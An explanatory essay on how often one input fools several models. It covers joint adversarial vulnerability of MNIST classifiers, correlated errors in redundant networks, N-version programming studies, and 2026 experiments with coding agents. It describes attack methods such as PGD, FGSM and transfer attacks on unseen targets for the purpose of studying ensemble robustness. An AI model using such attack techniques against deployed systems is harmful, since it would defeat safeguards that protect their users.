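# Measuring how often one input fools several models: evidence from MNIST-scale image classifiers and its limits

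## What joint vulnerability means and how it is counted

An ensemble combines the outputs of several machine-learning models into one decision. Engineers build ensembles because separately trained models tend to make somewhat different mistakes, so when one model gets an input wrong, the others can correct the error. An ensemble gives less protection the more often its models fail on the same input. *Verification-Aided Deep Ensemble Selection* (Amir, Zelazny and colleagues, 2022) describes the extreme case, in which ten networks behave identically in some region of the input space and their ensemble is no more robust there than any one of them.

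Joint vulnerability is the share of test inputs for which an attacker could make one slightly altered version that fools every model. Models' errors on ordinary inputs overlap by accident, but an attacker can search for inputs that fool them all. Jonas and Evans (2020), in *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles*, use the term for this risk and argue that an ensemble withstands a strong attacker only if its members' weak spots do not overlap. Researchers have studied the question mostly on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Its images are so small that thorough attacks take little compute and, for small networks, a computer can sometimes prove that no attack exists.

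### Digits, classifiers and small changes

MNIST holds 70,000 greyscale images of the digits 0 to 9, including 10,000 for testing. Each image has 28 × 28 pixels, represented as a list of 784 brightness values, usually scaled to between 0 and 1. A classifier turns this list into one of ten labels. A neural network does this by computing a score for each digit and returning the digit with the highest score. The task is easy enough that Amir and colleagues trained very small networks, with a single hidden layer of 30 units, that labelled more than 96% of the test images correctly.

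An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model misclassifies it. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make, and a value of ε is meaningful only alongside the norm used to measure that change. Most work on MNIST uses the ℓ∞ norm, which lets the attacker change all 784 pixels by up to ε each. The ℓ2 norm instead limits the square root of the summed squared pixel changes to ε. A change of 0.3 in every pixel has a size of 0.3 under ℓ∞ but 8.4 under ℓ2.

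Perturbation budgets on MNIST are large. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. They point out that an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same flat grey, which defeats any classifier. Above 0.5, joint vulnerability therefore approaches 100% for reasons unrelated to the models.

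In a white-box attack the attacker knows everything about the models, including their weights, and can therefore compute gradients: how much, and in which direction, a small change in each pixel would alter the model's loss. (The loss is a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct digit.) The standard white-box method is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts from a random point within the budget, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, pulls back any pixel that has left the permitted range, and repeats:

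$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

Here $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $y$ its correct label, $L$ the loss, $\alpha$ the step size, and $\Pi$ the operation that pulls the pixels back.

Mądry and colleagues attacked a network that they had trained specifically to resist such attacks. One run of 40 steps, each of size 0.01, left accuracy at 93.2%. With 100 steps and 20 random starts, accuracy fell to 89.3%. The network and the perturbation budget were the same in both tests, so the longer search found adversarial examples that the shorter one had missed. These figures don't show how many more an even longer search would find.

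PGD extends easily to several models. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) replaces the loss of one model with the average loss of all the target models, then maximizes that average. This is a joint attack, a search for one input that fools every model. However, the search can raise the average by making an already fooled model more wrong while another model stays correct. *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (Perdomo and Singer, 2019) avoids this with a loss that stops counting a model once that model errs, so only the models that still answer correctly drive the search.

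### The definition, and what "fooled" can mean

Take models $f_1, \dots, f_n$ and test images $x_1, \dots, x_N$ with correct labels $y_1, \dots, y_N$. Joint vulnerability at budget ε is

$$V(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\,\#\left\{\, i \;:\; \text{some } x' \text{ with } \|x' - x_i\| \le \varepsilon \text{ has } f_j(x') \neq y_i \text{ for every } j \,\right\}$$

Joint vulnerability requires a single altered image $x'$ on which all the models fail. Finding a different altered image for each model is not enough.

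In this formula, an input fools the models if every model gives it a wrong label, even if the labels differ. Amir and colleagues count this way, and in one of their examples, a single perturbation makes one network classify a handwritten 9 as a 2 and another classify it as a 7. Jonas and Evans use a stricter condition for ensembles that accept an answer only when all members agree, requiring every model to give the same wrong label. The perturbed 9 would not count as a successful attack under this condition, because the two networks disagree and the ensemble would reject the image.

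How much the choice matters depends on how often models make the same mistake. In *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021) made adversarial examples against one model and tested them on a second, using Fashion-MNIST (images of clothing in the same format as MNIST) and two sets of colour photographs. When the second model erred, it gave the same wrong label as the first most of the time. But in one test on photographs, it gave a different wrong label in about 20% of outcomes, even though the two models had the same architecture and initial weights, and larger perturbations did not reduce that share. A count of identical mistakes will therefore be somewhat lower than a count of all mistakes, and the gap may not close as the perturbation budget grows.

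A looser standard asks only that more than half of the models be wrong. The three conditions nest: if all models give the same wrong label then all are wrong, and if all are wrong then a majority is. For given models, images and budget, the measured share can only stay level or rise as one moves from the strictest condition to the loosest. (A majority vote adds a complication. Jonas and Evans count it as defeated only when more than half of the models agree on one wrong label, which is harder to bring about than a mere majority of errors.)

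Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues count a model as compromised when its prediction on the altered image differs from its own prediction on the original, regardless of the correct label. If the model classified the original correctly, this is the same as misclassifying the altered image. The two criteria differ when the model misclassified the original, because a perturbation that happens to correct the error counts as a compromise, while one that leaves the error in place does not. Their MNIST models reached average accuracies of 98.0% to 99.2%, so the choice of criterion affects few images there, though it would affect many on a harder task.

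The measured rate also depends on which images are tested. Perdomo and Singer used only images that all their models had classified correctly, as did Waseda and colleagues. Amir and colleagues narrowed the selection further, to 200 images that all ten of their MNIST networks correctly read as 0, the digit those networks handled best. Such filtering makes sense if the aim is to isolate the effect of the perturbation, but it removes the images on which the models already fail together without an attack. A rate from filtered images is therefore a different quantity from a rate over the whole test set, even at the same ε.

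### Separate vulnerability, joint vulnerability and system failure

Suppose a researcher attacks model A and finds adversarial examples near 80% of the test images, then attacks model B and finds them near 70%. The experiment shows that each model is vulnerable near most images, but possibly to different inputs. It does not show whether a single input fools both models, or whether a system combining them fails.

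Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, draw the same distinction for the safeguards around language models. They separate co-vulnerability, where each component faces an input tailored to it; co-failure, where the components face the same input; and the failure rate of the assembled system. In their account, the co-vulnerability rate does not bound either of the other two.

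Joint vulnerability, as defined above, cannot exceed the share of images for which every model can be fooled by some nearby input, even if that input differs between models. This is because an input that fools all the models also fools each one. Measured rates can violate this inequality because experiments count only the fooling inputs that a search finds, and a joint attack sometimes succeeds where a weak attack on a single model failed.

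Models A and B can each be fooled by inputs near the same image without any single input fooling both. The inputs that fool A form one region around the original image and the inputs that fool B form another, and the two regions may not overlap. *Do Deep Minds Think Alike?* (2020) reports attacks on four classifiers that fooled any chosen subset and left the predictions of the rest unchanged. The attacks worked for all 15 non-empty subsets, from single classifiers to all four.

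Perdomo and Singer give an MNIST example in which the inputs that fool several models can be counted exactly. They trained five linear classifiers to distinguish the digits 0, 1 and 2. For each classifier, they blanked out a random 75% of the pixels during training so that the five relied on largely different parts of the image. All five were more than 97% accurate. The test used 100 images that all five classified correctly and allowed perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of up to 1.3.

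With noise designed for a single classifier, at least one of the five classifiers still answered correctly on every one of the 100 images, and on average four did. Even at a noise budget of 40, at least one was still correct on 99% of the images. But for 70 of the 100 images, an exhaustive search at the original budget of 1.3 found a perturbation that fooled all five classifiers. An attack on the average of the five had found one for only 45. The exhaustive search is possible because, for linear classifiers, the space around an image splits into convex regions, one for each possible combination of answers (3⁵ = 243 for five classifiers and three digits), and a computer can check each region in turn.

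For the same models, images and budget, one search method gave 0%, another 45%, and the exact calculation 70%. This example shows that joint vulnerability can't be inferred from attacks on one model at a time. However, Perdomo and Singer had made their classifiers artificially different, and neural networks trained on full images usually have more in common.

Whether the combined system fails depends on how it combines its members' outputs. If all members must agree, the system gives a wrong answer exactly when one input draws the same wrong label from every member. Under majority voting, the attacker needs that label from only a majority. Averaging scores is less predictable, because the ensemble can be right when every member is wrong, or wrong when one member is right. Suppose that, for the handwritten 9 again, the first network gives the digits 9, 2 and 7 the scores 5, 6 and 0, while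 the second gives them 5, 0 and 6. Both networks are wrong, but the averages are 5, 3 and 3, so the ensemble correctly answers 9. Now suppose the first network scores the 9 at 2 and the 2 at 10, while the second scores them at 5 and 1. The second network is right, but the first network's high score for the 2 brings the averages to 3.5 and 5.5, so the ensemble is wrong. The outcome is predictable only when the members agree. If every member scores the same wrong digit above the right one, the average does too.

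### The correlation identity

When two models see the same inputs, one formula connects their separate failure rates to their joint one. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the shares of inputs on which each model fails, and let ρ be the correlation between the two failures, scoring each failure as 1 and each success as 0. Then

$$P(\text{both fail}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2, \qquad \text{where } \sigma_j = \sqrt{p_j(1-p_j)}$$

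The formula is an identity, so it holds for any two models. The probability that both fail is the mean of the product of their 0-or-1 scores. The mean of a product equals the product of the means plus the covariance. The covariance is ρ times the product of the two standard deviations, $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, which have the square-root form above for 0-or-1 scores.

The first term, $p_1 p_2$, is the independence baseline, the joint failure rate expected if the models failed independently. For accurate models, the second term can easily be much larger. Two digit classifiers that each misread 2% of the 10,000 MNIST test images would share 4 errors if they failed independently, but 102 if their errors had a correlation of 0.5.

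Correlations from different pairs of models are hard to compare, because ρ can reach 1 only when the two models' failure rates are equal. If one model fails on 1% of inputs and the other on 5%, ρ is at most about 0.44, even when the worse model fails on every input that the better one does.

The identity requires that both scores in each pair refer to the same input. Attacking each model separately breaks this condition, because A's score and B's score then refer to different images. Applying the formula to these scores still gives the share of original images near which both models are separately vulnerable, but not the share near which a single input fools both.

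### Closing in on the true value from both sides

Whether an image is jointly vulnerable depends on every input within the budget, and there are far too many to try. A successful joint attack finds an input that fools all the models, which proves that the image is jointly vulnerable. The share of images with a successful attack is therefore a lower bound on the share that are jointly vulnerable. A failed attack doesn't prove that an image is safe, because a better search might succeed, and researchers have repeatedly broken defences that had looked strong only because the attacks on them were weak.

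The upper bound comes from certificates. A certificate is a mathematical proof that no input within the budget causes the stated failure, and a certifier is a program that searches for such proofs. If it succeeds for a share $c$ of the images, joint vulnerability is at most $1 - c$. Certifiers often use conservative approximations, so an image without a certificate may still be safe. For failures that involve every model, it is enough to prove that one model is robust around an image, since no input within the budget can then fool them all. Jonas and Evans use this shortcut as a baseline. It misses images near which each model can be fooled but no single input fools them all. Certifying those images requires a proof about all the models at once.

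In a toy case with two models and ten images, model A has a fooling input near eight of the images and model B near seven. Both models have fooling inputs near six of the images, but a single input fools both near only three. An attack finds such an input near two of those three, and a certifier rules one out near five other images.

| Images | Own input fools A | Own input fools B | One input fools both | What the researcher learns |
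|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | yes | yes | yes | attack succeeds |
| 3 | yes | yes | yes | nothing |
| 4, 5 | yes | yes | no | nothing |
| 6 | yes | yes | no | certifier rules it out |
| 7, 8 | yes | no | no | certifier rules it out |
| 9 | no | yes | no | certifier rules it out |
| 10 | no | no | no | certifier rules it out |

The true joint vulnerability is 0.3. The researcher, who sees only the last column, knows that it lies between 0.2 and 0.5. The researcher could distinguish images 3, 4 and 5 only with a better attack or a better certifier. Only image 6 needs a joint proof. At least one model is robust on its own near each of images 7 to 10, so the shortcut could cover those four.

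The toy case also shows that the correlation identity can fail badly when each model's failure rate is measured on its own inputs. With $p_1 = 0.8$ and $p_2 = 0.7$, the independence baseline is 0.56, so the true joint vulnerability of 0.3 would require a correlation of about −1.4, which is impossible because a correlation cannot be below −1. Two models that fail on 80% and 70% of the same set of inputs must fail together on at least half of it. The joint vulnerability can be 0.3 here only because the two rates describe different inputs.

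The bracket holds only if the attack and the certificate use the same models, images, norm, budget and definition of "fooled". The definition is easy to overlook. Jonas and Evans show that a proof that the averaged ensemble stays correct around an image rules out any nearby input to which every member assigns the same wrong label, but members could still assign different wrong labels to an input, as the 9 with averaged scores of 5, 3 and 3 illustrates. A joint attack that accepts any wrong labels could therefore succeed on the same image without contradicting the proof.

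The bracket also covers only the images tested. An estimate for handwritten digits in general needs to include sampling error. For a true rate of 30% and a random sample of 1,000 images, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points.

With real networks, attacks can miss most of the cases in which one input fools two models. Amir and colleagues took all 45 pairs of their ten small MNIST networks and asked, for each of the 200 images of zeros and each of six ℓ∞ budgets from 0.01 to 0.06, whether one input could make both networks wrong, which gave 54,000 cases. The best of three gradient-based joint attacks found such an input in 5,574 cases (10%). An exact verifier, which either produces a fooling input or proves that none exists, found one in 16,826 cases (31%), about three times as many. The verifier ran out of time on only about 1% of such pairwise questions, so the true share for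 these pairs, images and budgets is known almost exactly.

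## Two digit classifiers that check each other on ordinary images

Classifiers can share mistakes even without an attacker. Measuring their joint failure rate on unaltered test images takes only two lists of predictions. This rate matters to engineers of safety-critical equipment, who often run two different components in parallel and act only when both give the same output. *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* (Doran and Reif, 2020) tested this arrangement on MNIST.

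The two classifiers are small neural networks designed for a programmable chip. In the fully connected network, every unit receives the output of every unit in the layer before. The convolutional network slides small filters across the image. Both save hardware by using a single bit for each weight and each value passed between units. Both were trained on the 60,000 MNIST training images. The convolutional network takes longer, at 328 microseconds per image against 8, but it misread 0.42% of the 10,000 test images, compared with 1.60% for the fully connected network.

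The pair answers only when both networks choose the same digit. It answered correctly on 98.23% of the images and wrongly on 0.19%. The networks disagreed on the other 1.58%, so the pair gave no answer.

### Counting the shared errors

Doran and Reif don't report how often both networks were wrong. Their 1.58% of undecided images mixes cases where one network was right with cases where both were wrong but chose different digits. The joint failure rate still follows from their figures. Both networks were right on 98.23% of the images, so at least one was wrong on 1.77%. The sum of the two separate error rates counts every shared error twice, which gives

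$$1.60\% + 0.42\% - 1.77\% = 0.25\%$$

or 25 images. On 19 of them the networks chose the same wrong digit, and the pair accepted it. On the other 6 they chose different wrong digits, and the disagreement exposed the error.

If the networks failed independently, the joint failure rate would be 0.016 × 0.0042 = 0.0000672, or about 0.0067%. That is less than one image in 10,000, and the observed count is about 37 times as high. Solving the correlation identity for ρ gives

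$$\rho = \frac{0.0025 - 0.0000672}{\sqrt{0.016 \times 0.984}\;\sqrt{0.0042 \times 0.9958}} \approx 0.30$$

The correlation of 0.30 is stronger than it looks because the two networks' error rates are so unequal. Even if all 42 of the convolutional network's errors had been among the fully connected network's 160, the correlation would have been only about 0.51.

The check caught 23 of the convolutional network's 42 errors. It also rejected 135 images that the convolutional network had classified correctly, because the weaker network misclassified them. That trade is worthwhile if refusals do little harm, as may be the case in a machine that can stop safely. Using one network and refusing any answer whose score is barely above the runner-up's takes less computation, but when Doran and Reif tried this, wrong answers fell only marginally as refusals rose.

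In hardware, the fully connected network outputs only a 0 or a 1 for each digit, and when two digits tie, the software reports the lower one. This tie-breaking rule could have produced some of the 19 identical wrong answers.

### The other pairs

Doran and Reif tested five networks in all, varying the number of bits, and published results for all ten pairs. The same arithmetic applies to each pair.

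| Pairs | Both wrong (images) | Same wrong digit | Expected if independent | Ratio | Correlation | Share of the better network's errors in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected with convolutional (6 pairs) | 23–31 | 17–25 | 0.6–0.8 | 37–41 | 0.29–0.34 | 57–63% |
| Two convolutional (3 pairs) | 24–27 | 21–25 | 0.16–0.21 | 117–165 | 0.53–0.67 | 57–69% |
| Two fully connected (1 pair) | 126 | 112 | 2.4 | 52 | 0.81 | 83% |

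Two convolutional networks look three or four times as dependent as a mixed pair by the ratio, but about equally dependent by the last column. If the worse network also fails on a fraction $s$ of the better network's errors, the joint failure rate is $s$ times the better network's error rate. Dividing this by the independence baseline gives the ratio, which equals $s$ divided by the *worse* network's error rate. For the first pair that is 0.595 / 0.016, or 37. The ratio therefore rises as the worse network improves, even if $s$ stays the same, so a claim that two models fail together "100 times more often than chance" means little without their error rates.

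The second column, which counts the images both networks got wrong, matters most to someone relying on the pair. In nine of the ten pairs, that count was between 23 and 31. Replacing the fully connected network with a convolutional one that made less than a third as many errors barely changed it. A small core of images that nearly all of these networks misclassified would explain this, but the published totals don't show which images they were.

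### What 25 images can settle

The standard error of a count of rare events is roughly its square root, so the 25 joint failures have a standard error of about 5. The exact 95% confidence interval for the true joint failure rate is about 0.16% to 0.37%, or 24 to 55 times the independence baseline, so chance overlap can't explain the result. But there are too few failures to show whether the ratio is nearer 25 or 50, or to rank the mixed pairs, whose counts of 23 to 31 all lie well inside one another's intervals. The count of 19 identical mistakes is even less certain, with an interval of about 11 to 30 images.

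Halving the width of such an interval takes about four times as many images, and better classifiers make fewer shared errors on a test set of fixed size.

Showing that two accurate models fail independently is even harder. Even if the first pair had shared no errors on the 10,000 test images, their true joint failure rate could still have been as high as about 0.03% (the upper 95% limit), more than four times the rate expected under independence. No result on a test set of this size could have confirmed that these networks fail independently.

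These intervals also treat the networks as fixed. Retraining the same designs from different random starting weights would change their errors somewhat, and a single trained copy of each doesn't show by how much.

### Why separately built systems fail together

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) explains how systems can fail on the same inputs without any contact or copying between them. The paper, written at NASA, is about computer programs, but the mathematics also applies to classifiers. In a large population of models that a training procedure could produce, let θ(x) be the proportion that fail on input x. θ is near 0 for an easy image and near 1 for an image that nearly all models misread.

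Draw two models at random, independently of each other. On a given image x, each fails with probability θ(x), so both fail with probability θ(x)². Now average over images drawn from ordinary use:

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = E[\theta]^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

The first term, E[θ]², is the independence baseline, and the excess is the variance of θ across images. The variance is zero only if every image is equally hard, apart from a set of images with probability zero. Any other variation in difficulty makes the variance positive and raises the average joint failure rate above the baseline.

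Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that are always tossed under the same condition. Each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another, and each condition occurs half the time. Over many tosses, each coin lands tails half the time, and both land tails together ½ × 0.4² + ½ × 0.6² = 26% of the time. This is higher than the 25% expected from multiplying their overall rates because the coins share the condition, even though neither influences the other.

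The effect is far larger for accurate classifiers. Suppose that 99% of images have θ = 0.001 and the other 1% have θ = 0.5. The average model fails on 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.599% of images, so the independence baseline is about 0.0036%. The joint failure rate is 0.99 × 0.001² + 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.25%, about 70 times as high, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% of images with θ = 0.5.

Adding more models would not help much here. A majority vote among three would be wrong on half of the hard images, as a single model is, so the error rate would fall only from 0.6% to 0.5%. If the models failed independently, it would fall to about 0.01%. On any image that more than half of the model population gets wrong (θ above one half), adding voters makes the result worse. Eckhardt and Lee considered a milder hypothetical case, in which no input defeated more than 10% of programs and the average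 program failed on about 0.02% of inputs. A majority vote needed 17 programs to bring its failure rate below one in a billion, whereas 5 would be enough if the programs failed independently.

The formula describes two draws from one population. For a fully connected and a convolutional network, each design has its own difficulty function, and the variance becomes a covariance:

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

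In Doran and Reif's mixed pairs, the covariance is positive and accounts for almost the whole joint failure rate. It could in principle be negative if the images that were hard for one design were easy for the other, and the two designs would then fail together less often than independent ones.

The model describes averages over many draws. A particular pair may do better or worse, as Eckhardt and Lee point out, and two programs may even fail on entirely separate inputs. The model also doesn't explain why an image is hard. Illegible handwriting, a lack of similar training images, and a wrong test label all raise θ in the same way. If the label is wrong, a classifier that reads the digit correctly is counted as failing.

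### Independently written programs

The idea that separately built versions can compensate for one another's errors comes from N-version programming, a technique from the 1970s. Several teams each write a program from the same specification, all the programs run on each input, and the system uses the majority output. Advocates of the technique calculated its reliability by assuming that the programs failed independently.

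The best-known test of that assumption is *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986), which studied 27 programs written by students at two universities. Each student worked alone from the same specification for a simple anti-missile system that decides from radar points whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and recorded a failure whenever any of a program's 241 outputs differed from that of a carefully checked reference program.

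Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. Yet two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently, their separate failure rates would imply about 126 such inputs. Eight programs failed at once on each of two inputs. Programs from one university often failed together with programs from the other, so sharing a university didn't explain the overlap.

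Programs that share a mistake don't always fail on the same inputs, so counting common faults isn't enough to show how much their failures overlap, which has to be measured on the inputs. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which goes wrong when the computer rounds. This fault made each of their programs fail between 71 and 206 times, but it made more than one of them fail on the same input only eight times. In another case, programmers checking whether three points lie on a line forgot one of the possible arrangements. That fault made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program failed on all 37 inputs where the second did.

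Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to one small problem. They rejected reliability figures that assume the versions fail independently, but not N-version programming itself.

### From programs to learned models

Machida (2019) applied the idea to trained models in *N-version Machine Learning Models for Safety Critical Systems*. Machida measures overlap as the number of inputs both models get wrong divided by the number the more accurate model gets wrong. The last column of the table above shows this ratio, which is 0.60 for Doran and Reif's first pair. If a two-model system fails only when both models are wrong, its failure rate is the overlap times the more accurate model's error rate.

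Machida's proposal also allows the two models to receive different inputs, such as views from two cameras, or one model to receive both. An experiment by Doran and Reif suggests why this might help. They took the eleven 8s that their convolutional network had misclassified and rotated each through a full circle in one-degree steps. The network recognised every one of them at some angle, though in use nobody would know which angle to trust.

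Later in 2019, Machida's *On the Diversity of Machine Learning Models for System Reliability* compared three learning algorithms on MNIST: a convolutional network, a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) and a support vector machine, which separates classes with a boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples. The convolutional network was the most accurate and got 98.91% of the test images right. At least one of the three models was right on 99.34%, so all three failed on 66 images. Those 66 made up about 61% of the convolutional network's 109 errors, even though the three algorithms have little in common.

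That 99.34% is the accuracy of a perfect judge that always picks a correct model when there is one. A real voting rule must work without the correct answer, and Machida found that a majority vote of three models did not always beat the best one alone. Similarly, at least one of two of Doran and Reif's convolutional networks was right on 99.74% of the images, but adding the two networks' scores gave 99.66%, five images more than the better network's 99.61%.

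### Object detectors and coding agents in 2026

A digit classifier gives one answer per image, but an object detector has to find every car and pedestrian in view, so it isn't obvious what counts as a failure. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, compared two definitions on images from a driving simulator. The older one treats a whole frame as wrong if the detector makes any error in it. The newer one calculates the share of objects in each frame that all detectors got wrong, counting every object that is present or that some detector reports, and averages this over frames.

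By the frame-level definition, their first two detectors were wrong on about 31% and 40% of frames and wrong together on 29%. Independence would give about 12%, so the ratio is 2.4, compared with 37 for digits. However, the correlation is about 0.74, more than twice as high as for Doran and Reif's first pair. With error rates this large, the ratio could not have exceeded about 2.5. Comparing ratios alone would make the detectors look nearly independent, even though the better one almost never failed without the other.

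Part of that overlap comes from counting errors by frame. If one detector misses a cyclist and the other misses a van in the same frame, both have failed on that frame, although they made different mistakes. Counting by object lowered the same two detectors' shared errors to 9.6%.

Nagao and Machida compared all 21 pairs of seven detectors and found that detectors with different architectures generally shared fewer errors than detectors from the same family. The best pair shared about 7%, and pairs within the YOLO family shared about 15%. However, the worst pair combined two different architectures, SSD and YOLOv5n. Their measure falls both when either detector gets more accurate and when the errors overlap less, so it can't separate the two effects. All the images came from one simulated town.

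Two other studies from 2026 also examine computer programs, this time written by language models. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with coding agents, which are language models that can write, run and correct code on their own. They used 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language to write programs from the original specification. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 entry tests and were then tested on a million random inputs.

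Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed. Even so, two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. The ratio of 3.7 is lower than in 1986, but it understates how concentrated the failures were, because each input counts once however many programs fail on it. The 21 programs that failed form 210 pairs, and in 121 of these, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. This is possible only if 16 of the 21 programs had identical sets of failures.

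The main cause was a geometry mistake. The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but when the points form an obtuse triangle, a smaller circle contains them. The mistake appeared in all three programming languages and across several companies' models.

Majority voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 in a million for a single program to 131 in a million across every possible trio. Most of the improvement came from outvoting one program that failed more than 10,000 times. No trio failed more than 419 times, but voting could not remove the failures that two or three members shared.

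*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covers many problems instead of one. Twelve language models, mostly small or older, wrote solutions to 224 programming-contest problems in five languages. For each pair of solutions that had passed some basic tests, the researchers compared the number of tests that both failed with the number expected if each solution's failures were spread at random over the tests. On average, 65.9% of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected.

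The overlap score used by Nogueira and colleagues is the correlation between the two solutions' failures multiplied by the square root of one less than the number of tests, so more tests raise the score even if the correlation stays the same. The average score on ordinary tests was 2.04, which means a correlation of about 0.7 or more, since each problem had at most ten such tests. On tests of extreme cases the score rose to 3.39, which they take as a sign that failures align more on difficult inputs. But there were about twice as many of those tests, which alone could explain much of the rise.

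Majority voting among three solutions achieved 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and voting among five achieved 44%. When all the solutions came from the same model, the figures dropped to 27% and 24%. Mixing programming languages helped a little, and changing the prompt hardly helped at all. No combination beat the best single model, which solved 98% of the problems for which its solutions had passed the basic tests.

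### When someone chooses the input

All of these experiments draw inputs from a fixed source, whether a test set, a simulator or a random generator. Eckhardt and Lee's formula depends on this, because it averages over the inputs that occur in use. An attacker chooses inputs rather than sampling them, and needs only one that fools both models. If only one input in a billion does so, it is enough for the attacker, even though it adds almost nothing to the joint failure rate.

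Joint vulnerability can exceed the joint failure rate by as much as the attacker's budget allows. On the images that Perdomo and Singer selected for their five linear classifiers, the joint failure rate was zero by design, but the joint vulnerability was 70%.

An image that both models misread without any alteration is jointly vulnerable at every budget, including zero. If any wrong answer counts as a failure, Doran and Reif's 0.25% is therefore a lower bound on the joint vulnerability of their first pair on the MNIST test images. For the 98.23% of images that both networks read correctly, the experiment doesn't show whether one altered version could fool both, so it gives no upper bound.

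## Adversarial images that carry over from one digit classifier to another

The easiest way to look for an input that fools two classifiers is to make an adversarial example against one, the source, and test it on the other, the target. The transfer rate is the share of these examples that also fool the target. Attackers rely on transfer when they can't inspect the target. They train their own model, make adversarial examples against it, and send those to the target. This has worked even against commercial services.

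A transfer experiment gives a lower bound on joint vulnerability. If an attack fools the source model on a share $s$ of the images, and a share $t$ of those adversarial examples also fool the target model, then for at least $s \times t$ of the images, some altered version fools both models. The true figure may be much higher, because the attack was designed to fool only the source.

### The first cross-model tables

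Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, were the first to measure this transfer on MNIST. They used an optimiser to find the smallest perturbation that made the source model assign an image to a chosen wrong class, and ran it until the model misclassified every image. They measured distortion as the root mean square change per pixel. Multiplying this by 28 gives the ℓ2 norm, so a distortion of 0.06 is an ℓ2 norm of about 1.7.

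They then showed each model's adversarial examples to the other models. The table gives the error rates for five of their six models. Two are linear classifiers, one trained with a weak penalty on large weights and the other with a strong one. Two are networks with two hidden layers, which have 100 units each in one network and 200 each in the other. The last builds on an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input.

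| Examples made against | Distortion | Linear, weak penalty | Linear, strong penalty | 100-unit network | 200-unit network | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak penalty | 0.062 | 100% | 22.7% | 2.0% | 3.9% | 2.7% |
| Linear, strong penalty | 0.14 | 71.9% | 100% | 48.1% | 47.0% | 34.4% |
| 100-unit network | 0.058 | 28.9% | 21.1% | 100% | 6.6% | 2.0% |
| 200-unit network | 0.065 | 38.2% | 23.8% | 20.3% | 100% | 2.7% |
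| Autoencoder | 0.086 | 23.4% | 24.8% | 9.4% | 6.6% | 100% |
| None (unaltered training images) | 0 | 6.7% | 21.2% | 0% | 0% | 0.6% |

Perturbations made against the 200-unit network fooled the 100-unit network 20.3% of the time. Gaussian noise with a larger distortion, 0.1, caused no errors in either network, so random noise doesn't explain these errors. Perturbations made against the 100-unit network fooled the 200-unit network only 6.6% of the time. Since examples made against either network can fool both, the higher rate is the better lower bound on how often one input can fool the pair.

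The rows aren't directly comparable, because each source model required perturbations of a different size. Examples made against the strongly penalised linear model transferred best, but their perturbations were more than twice as large as most of the others.

A further experiment separated the effect of a perturbation's size from that of its direction. Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 training images into halves and trained two networks of different shapes on one half and a third network on the other. Adversarial images made against the first network, at a distortion of 0.062, fooled the second 26.2% of the time and the third 5.9%. Enlarging the same perturbations to a distortion of 0.1 raised these rates to 98% and 43%. Random noise at the larger distortion caused errors on less than 3% of images.

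An attack that searches for the smallest perturbation stops as soon as the source model misclassifies the image, so the perturbation may be slightly too small to fool the target model. This partly explains the low rates in the table. For at least 98% of images, some perturbation of ℓ2 size 2.8 fooled both of the first two networks.

### An attack on one of twelve networks

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) tested whether an ensemble would cancel out the quirks of its members. They trained twelve maxout networks, in which each hidden unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums. The networks differed only in the random numbers used to set their initial weights, order the training data and choose which units to switch off at each training step.

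The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. It does this in one full-size step, whereas projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small ones. At ε = 0.25 (the ℓ∞ budget), FGSM caused a single maxout network to misclassify 89.4% of the images.

Goodfellow and colleagues used the same attack against an ensemble of twelve networks, which misclassified 91.1% of the resulting images. When they attacked only one member, the ensemble's error rate was 87.9%, which is 3.2 percentage points lower.

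These failure rates are for the combined system, so they don't show how often all twelve members were wrong. They are also lower bounds, since FGSM is a weak attack. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that ensembles are not resistant to adversarial examples, but twelve copies of one design that differ only by chance are a poor test of ensembles. Later researchers trained members to reduce transfer between them.

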